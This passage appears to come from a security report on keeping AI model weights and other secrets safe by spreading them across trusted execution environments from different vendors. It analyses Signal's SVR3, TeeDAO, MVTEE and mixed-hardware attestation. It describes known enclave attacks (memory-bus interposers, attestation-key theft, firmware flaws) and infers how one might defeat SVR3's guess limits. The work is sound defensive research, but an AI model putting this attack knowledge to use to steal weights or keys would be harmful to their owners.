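Compared with keeping the secret in one enclave, splitting it makes exposure 100 times less likely and copying it makes exposure 2.7 times more likely.

Joining a CPU enclave to another vendor's GPU has the same problem as copying the secret, because the model's weights are unencrypted in both and an attacker who breaks either one can read them. With the same invented 10% chance of a break in each, the chance that the weights are exposed is $1 - 0.9^2 = 0.19$, nearly twice that of a single design. Owners accept this risk because a large model needs a GPU, but the second vendor doesn't add a layer of protection.

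Shamir's secret sharing lets the owner of a secret $s$ choose how many shares are needed to recover it. The owner picks a random polynomial $f$ of degree $t$ with $f(0) = s$ and gives party $i$ the share $f(i)$. Any $t+1$ shares determine the polynomial and therefore the secret, while $t$ or fewer reveal nothing about the secret.

| Arrangement | What exposes the secret | Chance of exposure | What stops the service |
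|---|---|---|---|
| A full copy in each of three enclaves | Breaking any one | 0.271 | Losing all three |
| A CPU enclave joined to a GPU | Breaking either one | 0.19 | Losing either one |
| Three shares, any two rebuild the secret | Breaking any two | 0.028 | Losing any two |
| Three shares, all needed | Breaking all three | 0.001 | Losing any one |

### How Signal splits a recovery key

The messaging app Signal encrypts users' data so that Signal itself can't read it. A user who loses their phone also loses the key to their contacts, settings and groups. Secure Value Recovery 3 (SVR3), the key recovery service that Connell and colleagues built, lets the user get this key back with a short PIN. A four-digit PIN has only 10,000 possible values, which a computer could try almost instantly, so SVR3 has to limit the number of guesses even when the person guessing runs the servers.

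SVR3 uses Intel SGX on Microsoft Azure, AMD SEV-SNP on Google Cloud, and Nitro Enclaves on AWS. The enclaves that share a hardware type and a cloud form a trust domain, so SVR3 has $n = 3$ trust domains. It tolerates $t = 2$ broken ones. Using three clouds adds protection beyond using three hardware designs, because a technician who can fit an interposer in a Microsoft data center has no access to Google's or Amazon's.

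SVR3 uses an oblivious pseudorandom function, which lets a server process the PIN without seeing it. If each enclave checked the PIN directly, anyone who broke one of them could learn the PIN, and many people use the same PIN elsewhere. In the standard version of this function, recovery works as follows.

1. The user enters a code sent by text message, and the app receives a token. This stops strangers from using up someone else's guesses.
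2. The app connects to a server in each trust domain and checks its attestation against measurements built into the app.
3. The app converts the PIN into a point $P$ on an elliptic curve, multiplies it by a random number $r$, and sends $rP$ to each domain. The random number hides the PIN.
4. Domain $i$ adds one to the user's guess count, multiplies the point by a secret key $k_i$ that it created for this user, and returns $k_i r P$.
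5. The app removes $r$ to get $k_i P$ from each domain, and uses the three results to rebuild the user's key.

The servers never learn whether a guess was right. Each domain simply deletes its $k_i$ after answering $u$ requests, though the app can set up a new backup before then. Since $n$ domains give $u$ answers each and every guess uses $t + 1$ of them, the number of guesses is at most

$$\left\lfloor \frac{nu}{t+1} \right\rfloor$$

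With $n = 3$ and $t = 2$, this equals $u$. If $u$ were 10, an attacker would have a 0.1 per cent chance of guessing a random four-digit PIN. People don't choose PINs at random, so the real chance would be higher.

In Signal's configuration, the limit holds even after two domains are broken. The attacker can then compute two of the answers without limit, but every guess still needs the third domain, which stops after $u$ requests. The formula can fail for other configurations, because its proof assumes that each domain enforces its limit. With $t = 1$ and one broken domain, for example, a guess would need only one answer from the two honest domains, so the attacker would get $2u$ guesses, while the formula gives about $1.5u$.

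An attacker who breaks all three domains must still guess the PIN to get the user's key. But nothing limits their guesses any more, so a four-digit PIN would add almost no protection.

### Keeping the guess count from going backwards

The limit is useless if someone can restore an old guess count. SVR3 therefore keeps its database in enclave memory instead of on a disk that the host controls, with copies on seven servers in each production cluster.

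An interposer could still restore old memory on one of the servers. The servers agree on each new guess count through a modified version of Raft, a standard method for keeping copies of a database consistent. In ordinary Raft, any four of seven servers can approve a change, and two groups of four may have only one server in common. If an attacker rolls that server back after one group records a guess, the other group can approve changes as if the guess had never happened.

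SVR3 requires a larger group. With $m$ servers, of which up to $s$ may be rolled back, the number that must agree is

$$\left\lfloor \frac{m+s}{2} \right\rfloor + 1 = \left\lfloor \frac{7+2}{2} \right\rfloor + 1 = 5$$

Any two groups of five have at least three servers in common. If an attacker has rolled back two of those, the third still has the correct count. The service can keep running when two servers crash. Each log entry also contains a hash of the entries before it. Servers confirm that they will keep a new entry before the group gives it final approval.

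This defence assumes that an attacker can restore only whole pages of memory, but the encryption in newer SGX processors allows replay of blocks as small as 16 bytes. Connell and colleagues describe a remedy for SGX and SEV-SNP in which the program repeats a short calculation whenever something interrupts it. They estimate that this would add at most 37 milliseconds, but the version they tested doesn't include it. In the full version of their paper, they say they had no way to do the same on Nitro.

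### Cheap to run, but easier to interrupt

Connell and colleagues found that storing a key takes about 365 milliseconds when the servers are spread over several regions, and they report that recovering one takes almost the same time. Waiting for the servers accounted for 69 per cent of the 365 milliseconds and attestation for 30 per cent.

The reported cost of $0.0025 per user a year comes from a test system for 10 million users, which cost $2,110 a month. For a production system with 500 million users, the researchers estimate $37,663 a month, or $0.0009 per user a year. Each server needs less than 200 bytes of memory per user, so tripling the infrastructure is affordable. The same approach would be much more expensive for a secret as large as a model.

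The main drawback is availability, because recovery needs all three domains. If each works 99.9 per cent of the time and they fail independently, all three are working

$$0.999^3 \approx 99.7\%$$

of the time. That means about 26 hours a year without recovery instead of about 9. A permanent loss is worse. If one cluster loses its memory, the other two can't restore any of the backups. Most users would be unaffected because their phones still have the key and can create a new backup. But anyone who had already lost their phone would lose their data.

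Signal openly accepts this risk, writing in its documentation that it would "happily discard every secret in the system" to avoid leaking one. An AI company would find that choice harder if its only copy of the weights depended on the key. It would probably want to back up the key elsewhere, and a thief could then attack the backup instead.

Software updates are also slow. Enclaves running different versions of the code can't exchange data, which stops a malicious update from collecting old secrets, so each user's app has to move the backup to the new version. A new release of the app takes about 90 days to reach everyone, and Signal has to run both enclave versions in the meantime.

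It is unclear how much of SVR3 protects Signal's users today. In July 2024, Connell and colleagues said that part of it had reached millions of users and that the full system was still being rolled out. Its predecessor, SVR2, was in production with the same consensus method but in only one trust domain. The full version of the paper lists the machines SVR3 was using in all three clouds in June 2024, but the list doesn't show how many users' keys were split. Signal's documentation from that year doesn't settle this either. The app's public code contains the measurements it accepts, so an outsider could check which enclaves a current version uses.

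### TeeDAO: replacing shares before an attacker has enough

A stolen share can remain useful for years, so an attacker could collect shares by breaking SGX one year and SEV-SNP the next. SVR3 lets users replace their keys by entering their PIN again, but a database or a wallet that runs unattended needs a method that doesn't depend on its users. *Teedao* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that renews the shares automatically and removes servers whose hardware is no longer safe.

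To renew the shares, the servers jointly create a random polynomial $g$ of degree $t$ with $g(0) = 0$. Each server adds its value of $g$ to its old share:

$$f'(i) = f(i) + g(i), \qquad f'(0) = f(0) = s$$

Renewing the shares keeps the secret the same but places the new shares on a different polynomial, so an attacker can't combine a share stolen before the renewal with one stolen after it.

TeeDAO manages its servers as a committee of $n = 3t + 1$ members, of which up to $t$ may be broken at once. The committee has to be this large because a broken member can lie, for example by telling different members different things. A decision needs $2t + 1$ votes, so any two decisions have at least $t + 1$ voters in common, and at least one of these is honest.

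The committee removes unsafe hardware in five steps.

1. Members regularly download the vendors' lists of revoked firmware and compare them with the versions in each other's attestation reports.
2. If a member's version is on a list, the current leader proposes removing it and attaches the evidence.
3. The other members check the evidence themselves and vote.
4. The new committee creates new shares, and the removed member's old share becomes useless.
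5. Once its operator has patched the server, it can apply to rejoin. If it passes attestation, it receives a new share without anyone having to rebuild the secret.

No single administrator can decide who belongs to TeeDAO's committee, but the membership process works only for flaws that vendors disclose and put on their lists. Intel and AMD exclude interposer attacks from their threat models, so they may never revoke hardware because of one. An attacker with the Intel key stolen in TEE.fail could present fake enclaves that appeared fully up to date. TeeDAO can limit how many members use the same type of hardware, which would also limit the number of fake enclaves.

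If one flaw can break every enclave of a given type, the committee should have at most $t$ members of that type. Three types could then supply at most $3t$ members, one fewer than the committee needs, so TeeDAO requires at least four types. The prototype supports only three: SGX, TDX and Hygon CSV.

The mixed committees in the tests had this weakness. The four-member committee could tolerate one broken member but had two on TDX, and the seven-member committee could tolerate two but had three on TDX. A flaw that affected all TDX servers would have exposed the secret in either committee, so neither met Xu and colleagues' claim that TeeDAO tolerates the complete compromise of any TEE type. They count different versions of the same hardware as separate implementations, which makes the requirement easier to meet but helps only if a flaw is confined to one version.

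TeeDAO also makes a different trade-off from SVR3. A committee of four can lose one member and keep running, but any two shares are enough to rebuild the secret. If the members used four different designs, each with a 10 per cent chance of being broken, the chance of exposure would be about 5 per cent. With three shares, all of them needed to rebuild the secret, it would be 0.1 per cent.

### TeeDAO's speed, and what its 18 per cent means

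Xu and colleagues tested TeeDAO as a store for secret data. With 61 members, it handled up to 1.8 times as many writes per second as COBRA, an earlier system that also keeps data in shares. HotStuff, which uses similar voting but doesn't keep the data secret, was faster. A TDX-only committee reached 54 per cent of HotStuff's write speed with four members and 20 per cent with 61.

Mixing hardware did not cause a large extra slowdown. The mixed committee of four handled 25,100 writes per second, compared with 20,200 for an SGX-only committee and 36,100 for a TDX-only one. A mixed committee of seven took 5.5 seconds to change its membership and renew its shares. Larger committees take longer to do this. With 1,000 stored secrets, a TDX-only committee took about 2.4 seconds with four members and 36 seconds with 31.

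These tests ran on a local network where a message and its reply took less than a tenth of a millisecond. A committee spread over several clouds would have much longer delays. Xu and colleagues show that one program can coordinate different enclaves, but not how quickly it would run across separate companies' data centres.

TeeDAO can also use multi-party computation (MPC) to calculate with the secrets while they stay split. Xu and colleagues report that this adds less than 18 per cent overhead compared with the same type of MPC outside TeeDAO. That figure does not include the slowdown from MPC itself. If MPC made a task 1,000 times slower than an ordinary program, TeeDAO could make it almost 1,180 times slower.

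The tasks were also small, such as encrypting data with AES, finding the shortest path through a network, and simple machine learning. Logistic regression had the highest overhead, and most of the others had less than 10 per cent. The result shows that enclaves and committee management add little overhead to MPC, which is useful for someone who has already decided to use it.

### MVTEE: running copies to catch errors

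Several enclaves can also be used to check one another's results. *MVTEE* (Qin and Gu, 2025) runs different versions of the same model side by side and compares their outputs. An attack or fault that affects one version should make its output differ from the others'.

The system first divides the model into parts and prepares several variants of each. The variants do the same calculation but may use different AI software, mathematical libraries or compiler settings. Some change the model's structure without changing its result, for example by replacing one operation with several smaller ones. Variants can also run on different hardware, and the prototype supports SGX and TDX.

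A separate monitor enclave passes each user input to every variant of the first part, compares their outputs at a checkpoint, and sends an accepted result to the next part. The variants round numbers differently, so the monitor accepts small differences. By default all variants must agree, but a faster mode continues the calculation once most agree and checks the slower variants later.

For example, an attack called FrameFlip changes a single bit in OpenBLAS, a common mathematical library, to make a model give wrong answers. A variant that uses a different library is unaffected, so the monitor detects a disagreement. Qin and Gu also identify variants that should reveal the effects of several known flaws in the TensorFlow AI library.

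The tests covered seven image-recognition models on servers with SGX. Each model was divided into five parts, and each protected part had three variants. The table compares the throughput of the divided models with that of the originals. In a pipeline, the parts work on different images at the same time.

| Parts with three variants | One image at a time | In a pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| One of five | 16% to 56% lower | 82% to 209% higher |
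| Three of five | 39% to 64% lower | Between 15% lower and 11% higher |
| All five, using identical copies | 34% to 71% lower | 4% to 76% lower |

The increases come from the pipeline, not from the extra variants. In a separate test with identical copies, adding two copies of one part to the same pipeline reduced throughput by 5 to 56 per cent. Each protected part also needs about three times the computing power. The tested models are tiny compared with a large language model, and the tests did not use GPUs.

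Copying a model across several vendors' enclaves helps to detect tampering but does not keep its weights secret. In the invented example with three designs, an attacker who wanted to change a result unnoticed would have to break all three in matching ways, so the chance would be at most 0.001. An attacker who only wanted to read the weights would need to break only one, and the chance of that would be 0.271. Someone reading memory traffic with a passive interposer changes nothing, so the variants would still agree while the weights leaked.

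The monitor needs strong protection too, because it distributes the variants' keys and has access to the data at every checkpoint. Qin and Gu assume the monitor contains no errors. They suggest running it in the original SGX, which still detects replayed memory and has enough room for a small program.

### Splitting the key to a model's weights

An AI company could use secret sharing to split the key that decrypts a model's weights into three shares, each held by an enclave of a different design in a different cloud. A server's enclave would have to pass attestation with all three enclaves before it could combine their shares and decrypt the weights.

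This protects the stored key well, because an intruder who takes over the company's account with one cloud, or breaks one of the enclaves holding the shares, gets nothing useful. If three different organisations control the shares, any one of them can also prevent the model from running by refusing to release the key.

Splitting the key doesn't help if the server's own attestation is forged. All three holders of key shares check the same report, so an attacker with a stolen Intel attestation key could forge one that they all accept. They also need other evidence, such as a list of the company's known processors.

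Once the server's enclave has the key, it also has the whole model, and an attacker again needs to break only the CPU enclave or the GPU. Suppose the company had previously kept the key in one enclave of a third design. With the invented figures, an attacker would have had three designs to choose from and a 27.1 per cent chance of success. If three further designs hold the shares, the chance falls to

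$$1 - 0.9^2 \times 0.999 \approx 0.191$$

Almost all of the remaining risk comes from the server that runs the model. Splitting the key may not reduce the risk if the old key enclave used the same design as the server's CPU. A flaw in that design would expose the running model no matter how the company stored the key, so the chance of exposure would be 19 per cent either way. For a model that runs all day on many servers, splitting the key therefore protects mainly against stolen accounts and dishonest operators where the key is stored.

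### Can the secret stay split while it is in use?

A signing key can. Xu and colleagues adapted TeeDAO to BLS signatures, in which the signature on a message is the private key $x$ multiplied by a point $H(m)$ computed from the message. If the servers hold shares $x_i$ of the key, each can sign with its own share, and the results add up to a normal signature:

$$xH(m) = \sum_i \lambda_i \, x_i H(m)$$

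The $\lambda_i$ are public numbers that depend only on which servers take part. Nobody has to rebuild the key. An agent that pays from a cryptocurrency wallet could use such a scheme so that breaking one enclave would not expose its signing key. A password or an ordinary access key is different, because the agent has to send all of it to the service.

Running a neural network on shares is much harder. The servers can add two shared numbers without communicating, because each adds its own shares. If they multiply their shares, the products lie on a polynomial of degree $2t$, and the servers have to exchange messages to reduce the degree to $t$. They can handle many independent multiplications in one exchange, but each layer of a model needs the previous layer's result, so a model with many layers needs many exchanges, one after another.

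A rough calculation gives an idea of the delay. Take a language model with 80 layers. Each layer has about seven multiplication steps that must happen in order, even before counting operations such as normalisation, so ten exchanges per layer is a low estimate. If the servers are in different clouds and each exchange takes 30 milliseconds, one token takes at least

$$80 \times 10 \times 0.03\ \text{s} = 24\ \text{s}$$

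An answer of 500 tokens would take more than three hours in waiting time alone, not counting computation or data transfer.

Memory use also rises, because every server stores a share of every weight. If each share takes eight bytes, a 70-billion-parameter model needs 560 gigabytes on every server instead of 140, and a committee of four servers needs more than 2.2 terabytes in total. Each server also does the arithmetic for the whole model, plus extra work for functions that use more than addition and multiplication.

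On a network as fast as the one in TeeDAO's tests, the same 800 exchanges would take only about 0.05 seconds per token. But for a network that fast, the servers would have to be in the same building, where one operator could fit an interposer to all of them.

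## Do enclaves from different vendors fail independently?

Splitting a secret across three designs reduces the hypothetical 10 per cent risk to 0.1 per cent only if breaking one design does not help an attacker break the others. SVR3 and TeeDAO both depend on an assumption close to this.

Xu and colleagues assume that an attacker needs a separate exploit for each type of hardware. They base this on past attacks, which hit SGX mostly through speculative execution and side channels, and AMD's SEV through its memory encryption, its attestation and deliberately induced faults. Connell and colleagues argue that vendors patch many flaws quickly, so an attacker has to break every design before the user next replaces the key.

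Time matters a great deal if the breaks really are independent. Suppose the owner renews the shares every month, and a break in one month is useless in the next. A 10 per cent chance per year is about 0.87 per cent per month. The chance that all three designs fail in the same month, at some point in the year, is then about

$$12 \times \left(1 - 0.9^{1/12}\right)^3 \approx 0.000008$$

This is 125 times lower than 0.1 per cent. SVR3 could not follow such a schedule in 2024 because users had to re-enter their PINs, but Connell and colleagues planned to remove that step.

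The argument is weaker than it looks, because a vendor can't start on a patch until somebody reports the flaw. An attacker who finds a flaw and keeps it secret may be able to use it for years. Unrelated flaws in different vendors' designs can also be unpatched at the same time. Researchers found Fabricked and the TDX migration flaw within a few months of each other in 2025, and someone who knew about both might have been able to break both designs in the same month.

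Some processors also get their patches late. *StackWarp*, by Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues, exploits the stack-pointer flaw in AMD processors. According to The Hacker News' *New StackWarp Hardware Flaw Breaks AMD SEV-SNP Protections on Zen 1–5 CPUs* (2026), the attack can recover an encryption key from a single faulty signature. AMD issued updates in July and October 2025, before publication in January 2026, but did not plan to patch two embedded product lines until April.

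A patch may also leave similar flaws in place. In September, months after the fixes for Fabricked and BreakFAST, XCA's *Mior* (2026) described another software-only attack through AMD's Infinity Fabric. The host redirects the security processor's reads and writes to a device that the attacker controls, so the startup checks succeed even though the memory protections were never set up. A design that researchers have just broken may therefore be more likely than usual to be broken again.

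### Which attacks cross from one vendor to another?

In the table, "resisted" means the design blocks this kind of attack, and "excluded" means the vendor doesn't promise to stop it. "Not examined" means none of the attacks described so far tested that combination, which is not evidence that it is safe. The SGX column covers both generations. The table omits Arm CCA and Hygon CSV, whose columns would be almost entirely "not examined".

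| Attack class | Intel SGX | Intel TDX | AMD SEV-SNP | AWS Nitro | NVIDIA H100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speculative leakage | Broken: Foreshadow | Intel fixed a flaw in 2026 | Not examined | Partly resisted: dedicated cores | Not examined |
| Ciphertext comparison by the host | Resisted | Resisted | Broken: HyperTheft | Not examined | Not examined |
| Firmware error | Not examined | Broken: migration flaw | Broken: BreakFAST | Not examined | Not examined |
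| Malicious boot configuration | Resisted: signed setup code | Resisted: signed setup code | Broken: Fabricked, Mior | Not examined | Not examined |
| Bus observation | Excluded; broken: WireTap, TEE.fail | Excluded; broken: TEE.fail | Excluded; broken: TEE.fail | No promise from AWS | Relies on the sealed package |
| Dropped or replayed writes | Excluded in Scalable SGX; broken: Battering RAM | Excluded; broken: DDRop | Excluded on the bus; broken: CacheWarp, Battering RAM | No promise from AWS | Relies on the sealed package |
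| Attestation-key theft | Broken: Foreshadow, WireTap, TEE.fail | Broken: TEE.fail | Broken on Zen 3 | Not examined | TEE.fail misused a genuine report |
| Flaws in the protected software | Excluded | Excluded; broken: Heckler | Excluded; broken: Heckler | Excluded | Excluded |

Using several vendors works best against attacks that depend on one company's circuits or firmware. Fabricked, for example, depends on AMD leaving some setup work to the motherboard's firmware. Intel supplies signed software for that work, so an attacker who could use Fabricked against AMD would need a different attack for Intel.

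Memory-bus attacks such as TEE.fail and DDRop work against enclaves from more than one vendor. Intel and AMD servers use memory modules built to the same standard, so attackers can reuse much of the equipment and technique. Xu and colleagues list ten representative attacks, none of which observes or alters the memory bus, so their list makes the designs look more independent than they are.

### What one shared flaw does to the odds

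Suppose there is also a 5 per cent chance each year that someone finds a single flaw that breaks all three designs. This figure is invented too. If $c$ is the chance of the shared flaw and $p$ the chance of a separate break in each design, the chance of exposure is

$$c + (1-c)p^3 = 0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.001 \approx 5.1\%$$

Under the same assumptions, a secret in a single enclave would have a 14.5 per cent risk of exposure. Splitting the secret would reduce that risk by a factor of less than three, instead of 100. Even a shared flaw with a one-in-a-thousand chance would double the original 0.1 per cent risk.

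The usual improvements do little about a shared flaw. Adding a fourth design that has the same flaw only reduces the risk from 5.1 to 5.01 per cent. Renewing the shares every month doesn't help, because the attacker can collect all of them in the same month.

However, an attack method that works against several vendors' enclaves does not always make them fail together. TEE.fail and DDRop need physical access, which is harder to get in several clouds than in one. The 5.1 per cent figure applies to a flaw that works everywhere at once. Three designs in one building, under one operator, would come much closer to that case than three designs in separate clouds.

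### Does DDRop defeat SVR3's assumptions?

Nobody has published such an attack on SVR3, so what follows is an inference from the two designs.

DDRop would probably violate SVR3's assumption that an attacker can restore only whole pages of memory. DDRop discards individual writes, and processors write to memory in 64-byte lines, so the attacker could leave one line out of date while the other 63 on the page stayed current.

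It is less clear whether the attacker could get extra PIN guesses. To process a guess, an SVR3 server copies the user's record, the log entry and a progress counter onto a single page, checks them against a tree of hashes, and then raises the guess count. If only the stored record were out of date, the next check would catch it. The danger is that a cache line on that page could be out of date after the check has passed. The attacker would have to interrupt the program to force that line out of the processor's cache. The remedy that Connell and colleagues left out of their tested version is designed to prevent this.

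SVR3 tolerates two rolled-back servers per cluster, but that might not help if the attack worked. The servers agree on the log of guesses, but each applies it to its own copy of the user's key and guess count. A single server with an old count might keep answering after the others had deleted the key.

DDRop targets DDR5 memory, but the Intel Ice Lake and AMD Rome or Milan processors that SVR3 used in June 2024 take DDR4. Battering RAM is therefore more relevant to SVR3, and it can read SGX enclaves directly, so the attacker doesn't need to roll anything back. Every server in an SVR3 cluster holds the keys of all its users, so reading one of the seven servers would be enough to break that trust domain. The requirement that five servers agree protects the guess count but not the keys.

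An attacker who can forge attestation might not need to enter the cloud company's building. When a new server joins an SVR3 cluster, an existing server checks its measurement and sends it the whole database. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, the WireTap researchers used a forged report to join a test version of the Secret network and received its master secret. Someone attacking SVR3 would also need access to the cluster's network, and a check that new servers belong to the right cloud could stop them. But the same article says that Google does not sign a statement that an SEV-SNP machine is in its data centres. Researchers have also extracted the secret behind the attestation key on AMD's Milan processors, one of the two types SVR3 was using.

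If SGX and SEV-SNP both fail, Nitro alone enforces SVR3's limit on guesses. The system then depends on one company, as earlier recovery services did.

Nitro's record doesn't show that it would resist the same attacks. AWS says its memory encryption on Graviton processors protects against someone removing the memory modules, but makes no claim about attackers who tamper with a running machine. In June 2024, SVR3's Nitro servers used older Intel processors, apparently without memory encryption. An interposer on those servers could probably read the data directly. Signal was considering a move to Graviton, which would be an improvement.

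Suppose a flaw with a 5 per cent chance breaks SGX and SEV-SNP but not Nitro, which keeps its separate 10 per cent risk. The chance that all three domains fail is then

$$0.95 \times 0.001 + 0.05 \times 0.1 \approx 0.6\%$$

This is about six times worse than if the three were fully independent, but more than eight times better than if one flaw broke all three. The third design is worth having, even if nobody knows how strong it is.

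### Shared software and shared operators

SVR3 runs about 8,800 lines of C++ inside its enclaves. A serious bug in the code common to all three designs could expose every share, even if the hardware had no flaws. The phone app is another single point of failure, because it receives the PIN and rebuilds the user's key. Signal publishes the source code so that outsiders can look for problems.

Confidential virtual machines from different vendors often run the same operating system. *HECKLER*, by Schlüter, Sridhara and colleagues, showed that one kind of interrupt attack could work on both TDX and SEV-SNP. BadAML, an attack published in 2025, uses ACPI tables, which can contain code that the operating system runs with access to all of its memory. Edgeless Systems reproduced the attack on SEV-SNP. Trail of Bits found that these tables were unmeasured in WhatsApp's system. TDX can record the tables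 in its measurements, but this helps only if the verifier knows what they should contain.

A cloud company can also add the same layer of software to different designs. *Physical integrity* explains that on Azure, Microsoft runs software called a paravisor between the customer's operating system and either TDX or SEV-SNP. Microsoft has published the source code, but outsiders can't confirm that the running version matches it. A customer who splits a secret between the two designs on Azure therefore depends on the same Microsoft software for both shares, even though the chips come from different vendors.

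TeeDAO's prototype has a similar problem. Two of its three hardware types, SGX and TDX, depend on the same Intel attestation keys. The third, Hygon CSV, might share some old flaws with AMD's SEV-SNP, which would matter if a committee added AMD servers. A committee that limits each hardware type should probably count designs that share keys or major components as one type.

Even with separate clouds, a single organisation usually runs the whole service. Signal has accounts with Microsoft, Google and Amazon, so an intruder who took over its administrators' accounts could attack all three clusters at once. The enclaves are supposed to withstand this. Connell and colleagues considered using independent organisations instead, but thought reliable ones would be difficult and expensive to find.

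### Vendors under one government

Intel, AMD, NVIDIA and AWS are all headquartered in the United States. This matters a lot if two governments want to verify each other's compliance with an AI treaty, though it may not matter to an American company worried about criminals. Gloria Z thinks it would probably be unacceptable to rely only on vendors from one country. A government might pressure them to hand over signing keys or build in a backdoor.

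*Physical integrity*, whose author works for a blockchain company that uses TEEs, suggests that a government could legally compel a cloud operator to give it access to a server and compel Intel or AMD to disclose the chip's keys. The access and the keys together could defeat the enclave. In 2023, US agencies issued more than 11,000 national security letters, which demand records and usually forbid the recipient to tell the customer.

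The author calls the second part speculative. It has some support for Intel, which keeps a copy of the secret behind each SGX processor's certification key. But a demand for records doesn't obviously cover a signing key, and the article gives no example of anyone obtaining one this way. A treaty partner would still have to consider the possibility, since secrecy orders could hide such a demand.

Adding a Chinese design such as Hygon CSV would help with part of the problem. If an inspection system accepted a result only when enclaves from an American and a Chinese vendor both confirmed it, neither government could forge the result using only its own vendor's keys. To protect secret data, each country's enclave would have to hold only a share of it instead of a complete copy.

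Using vendors from both countries does not solve the problem of physical access. The inspected government controls the buildings and can put an interposer on a foreign server as easily as on a domestic one. For verification between states, the memory bus may therefore be a more serious common cause of failure than the vendors' nationality. Inspectors would need tamper-evident enclosures, supervised access or memory protection that current servers don't have.

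### Dividing trust between the chip maker and the operator

Google has proposed a division of trust that needs only one hardware vendor. *Confidential Federated Computations* (Eichner, Ramage and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that calculates statistics or trains models using data from many people's devices. Each device encrypts its data and specifies which computations may use it. A ledger inside an enclave holds the decryption keys and gives other enclaves access only for those computations. It also tracks past use, so that an analyst can't average out the random noise that protects individuals by repeating a query.

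Eichner and colleagues argue that users' privacy holds if either the hardware maker's guarantees hold or the rest of the platform remains uncompromised. An attacker therefore needs both a flaw in the enclave and someone in a position to exploit it. If each had an independent 10 per cent chance, the combined risk would be 1 per cent. Using three independent designs, each with a 10 per cent chance of failure, would lower the risk to 0.1 per cent, but the system would be much harder to run.

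Any ordinary enclave offers some of this protection, since most of the attacks in the table require both a flaw and control of the host. SVR3 has it in each of its three clouds. A user who distrusts Google must rely entirely on the hardware, with a 10 per cent risk, because Google writes the software and may also run the servers.

The two failures are also connected, because a dishonest operator has physical access to the hardware. Suppose such an operator has a 50 per cent chance of breaking the enclave:

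$$0.1 \times 0.5 = 5\%$$

Eichner and colleagues exclude physical attacks, saying that they require great sophistication and have no known mitigation. The first reason looks much weaker after TEE.fail and DDRop. They also exclude side channels and processor flaws, and acknowledge that their first version is not fully robust against a malicious data-centre operator who can exploit such flaws. They suggest adding multi-party computation later, so that breaking an enclave would not be enough to expose the data.

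## What does it cost to attest mixed hardware?

Anyone who spreads a secret or a model across several vendors' hardware has to check several kinds of attestation report. *RFC 9334*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, describes the general attestation architecture of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), with roles that don't depend on any vendor's design. The table applies the main roles to a service that releases the key to a model's weights.

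| Role | Task | Who does it in this service |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces evidence about its own state | The server's CPU enclave and its GPU |
| Endorser | Vouches for the hardware that signs the evidence | The chip vendor, or AWS for Nitro |
| Reference value provider | Supplies known-good versions and measurements | The vendors for firmware, the model's owner for its own software |
| Verifier | Checks the evidence and issues a result | An attestation service |
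| Relying party | Acts on the result | The key broker |

The architecture separates checking the evidence from acting on it, although one program often does both. Each new vendor adds an endorser, a source of reference values and a kind of evidence. The key broker may need few changes, because the verifier can turn all the evidence into the same kind of result.

A GPU server is what Birkholz and colleagues call a composite device. Each part produces its own evidence, and a lead attester collects it for the verifier. In NVIDIA's reference design, the lead attester is an agent inside the CPU enclave. The verifier therefore needs code and reference values for two vendors, even if all the servers are identical.

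### How the evidence differs

Sadri Sinaki, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) point out in *TrustMee* that Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP each use their own binary format for attestation, while NVIDIA's GPUs use an industry protocol called SPDM. The certificates and the measured fields differ too.

| | Intel TDX | AMD SEV-SNP | AWS Nitro Enclaves | NVIDIA GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format | Binary quote | Binary report | Signed document in CBOR, a compact data format | SPDM messages |
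| Certificates | Lead to Intel through the platform's certification key | Lead to AMD from a key tied to the chip and its firmware, or to a cloud company | Lead to AWS | Lead to NVIDIA from the chip's identity key |
| Revocation | Intel's lists | AMD's lists | Certificates expire within hours | NVIDIA's online service |
| Main measurements | One field for the initial virtual machine, others for software loaded later | One hash of the initial virtual machine | Separate hashes of the image, the kernel and the application | GPU firmware and settings |

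The same software therefore gives a different measurement on each CPU platform, and can give several on one platform. Feldman-Fitzthum and Murik explain in *Unifying Confidential Attestation* (2022) that the launch measurement in AMD's earlier SEV covers the starting state of the virtual processors as well as the firmware. SEV-SNP also measures that state, so a virtual machine with eight virtual processors can have a different measurement from one with four, even if they run identical software.

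Fields with the same purpose also have different names. An operator can attach a hash of the enclave's settings to the report. The field that holds it is called MRCONFIGID on TDX and HOSTDATA on SEV-SNP, so a verifier can't match the two by name.

Cloud companies add their own formats. Trustee, an open-source attestation framework, treats TDX and SEV-SNP on ordinary servers as two platforms and the same technologies on Microsoft Azure as two more. Azure wraps the chip's evidence in reports from a virtual trusted platform module (TPM), a software version of the component that stores and signs measurements.

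On Google's cloud, a Google-managed virtual TPM can sign a report about the bootloader and kernel, while AMD's security processor signs one about the hardware and firmware, according to Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation*. Google Cloud's *Remote attestation overview* says that with the older AMD SEV, the AMD hardware only encrypts memory and the virtual TPM does all the attesting. Two customers with AMD confidential virtual machines in the same cloud may therefore rely on signatures from different companies.

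### A small fleet with 108 configurations

Consider a hypothetical fleet with three CPU platforms and two GPU generations. The owner accepts three firmware versions for each of these and runs two software images. If the verifier checks each component separately, it needs

$$(3 + 2) \times 3 = 15$$

firmware entries. It also needs $3 \times 2 = 6$ launch measurements, because each image has a different measurement on each CPU platform. If the owner instead lists every complete configuration, the number of entries is

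$$(3 \times 3) \times (2 \times 3) \times 2 = 108$$

The gap widens as the fleet changes.

| Change to the original fleet | Extra entries with component checks | Extra entries with whole configurations |
|---|---|---|
| One more firmware version for one CPU platform | 1 | 12 |
| A fourth CPU platform | 5 | 36 |
| A third GPU generation | 3 | 54 |
| A third software image | 3 | 54 |

Component checks are easier to maintain, but they accept all 108 combinations, including ones nobody has tested. If a CPU firmware version turns out to be unsafe with a certain GPU version, the owner has to add a rule that excludes the pair. Listing whole configurations makes sense only when an auditor insists on approving each one.

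The six launch measurements are a minimum. If the AMD virtual machines came in four sizes, each with a different number of virtual processors, the two images would need eight measurements on AMD instead of two, raising the total to 12. Setting a minimum firmware version for each CPU platform and GPU generation could reduce the 15 firmware entries to five, but the verifier would then accept new firmware before the owner had reviewed it.

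Checking who controls each machine requires an entry for every chip. *TEE Anchor* has the organisation sign a certificate containing the processor's unique identifier. Intel puts this identifier in a certificate, AMD in the attestation report, and Arm CCA in a separate platform token. Issuing a certificate took at most 7.1 milliseconds, so issuing them for 10,000 servers would take little more than a minute of computing, but people would need much longer to confirm that all the servers are in the right building.

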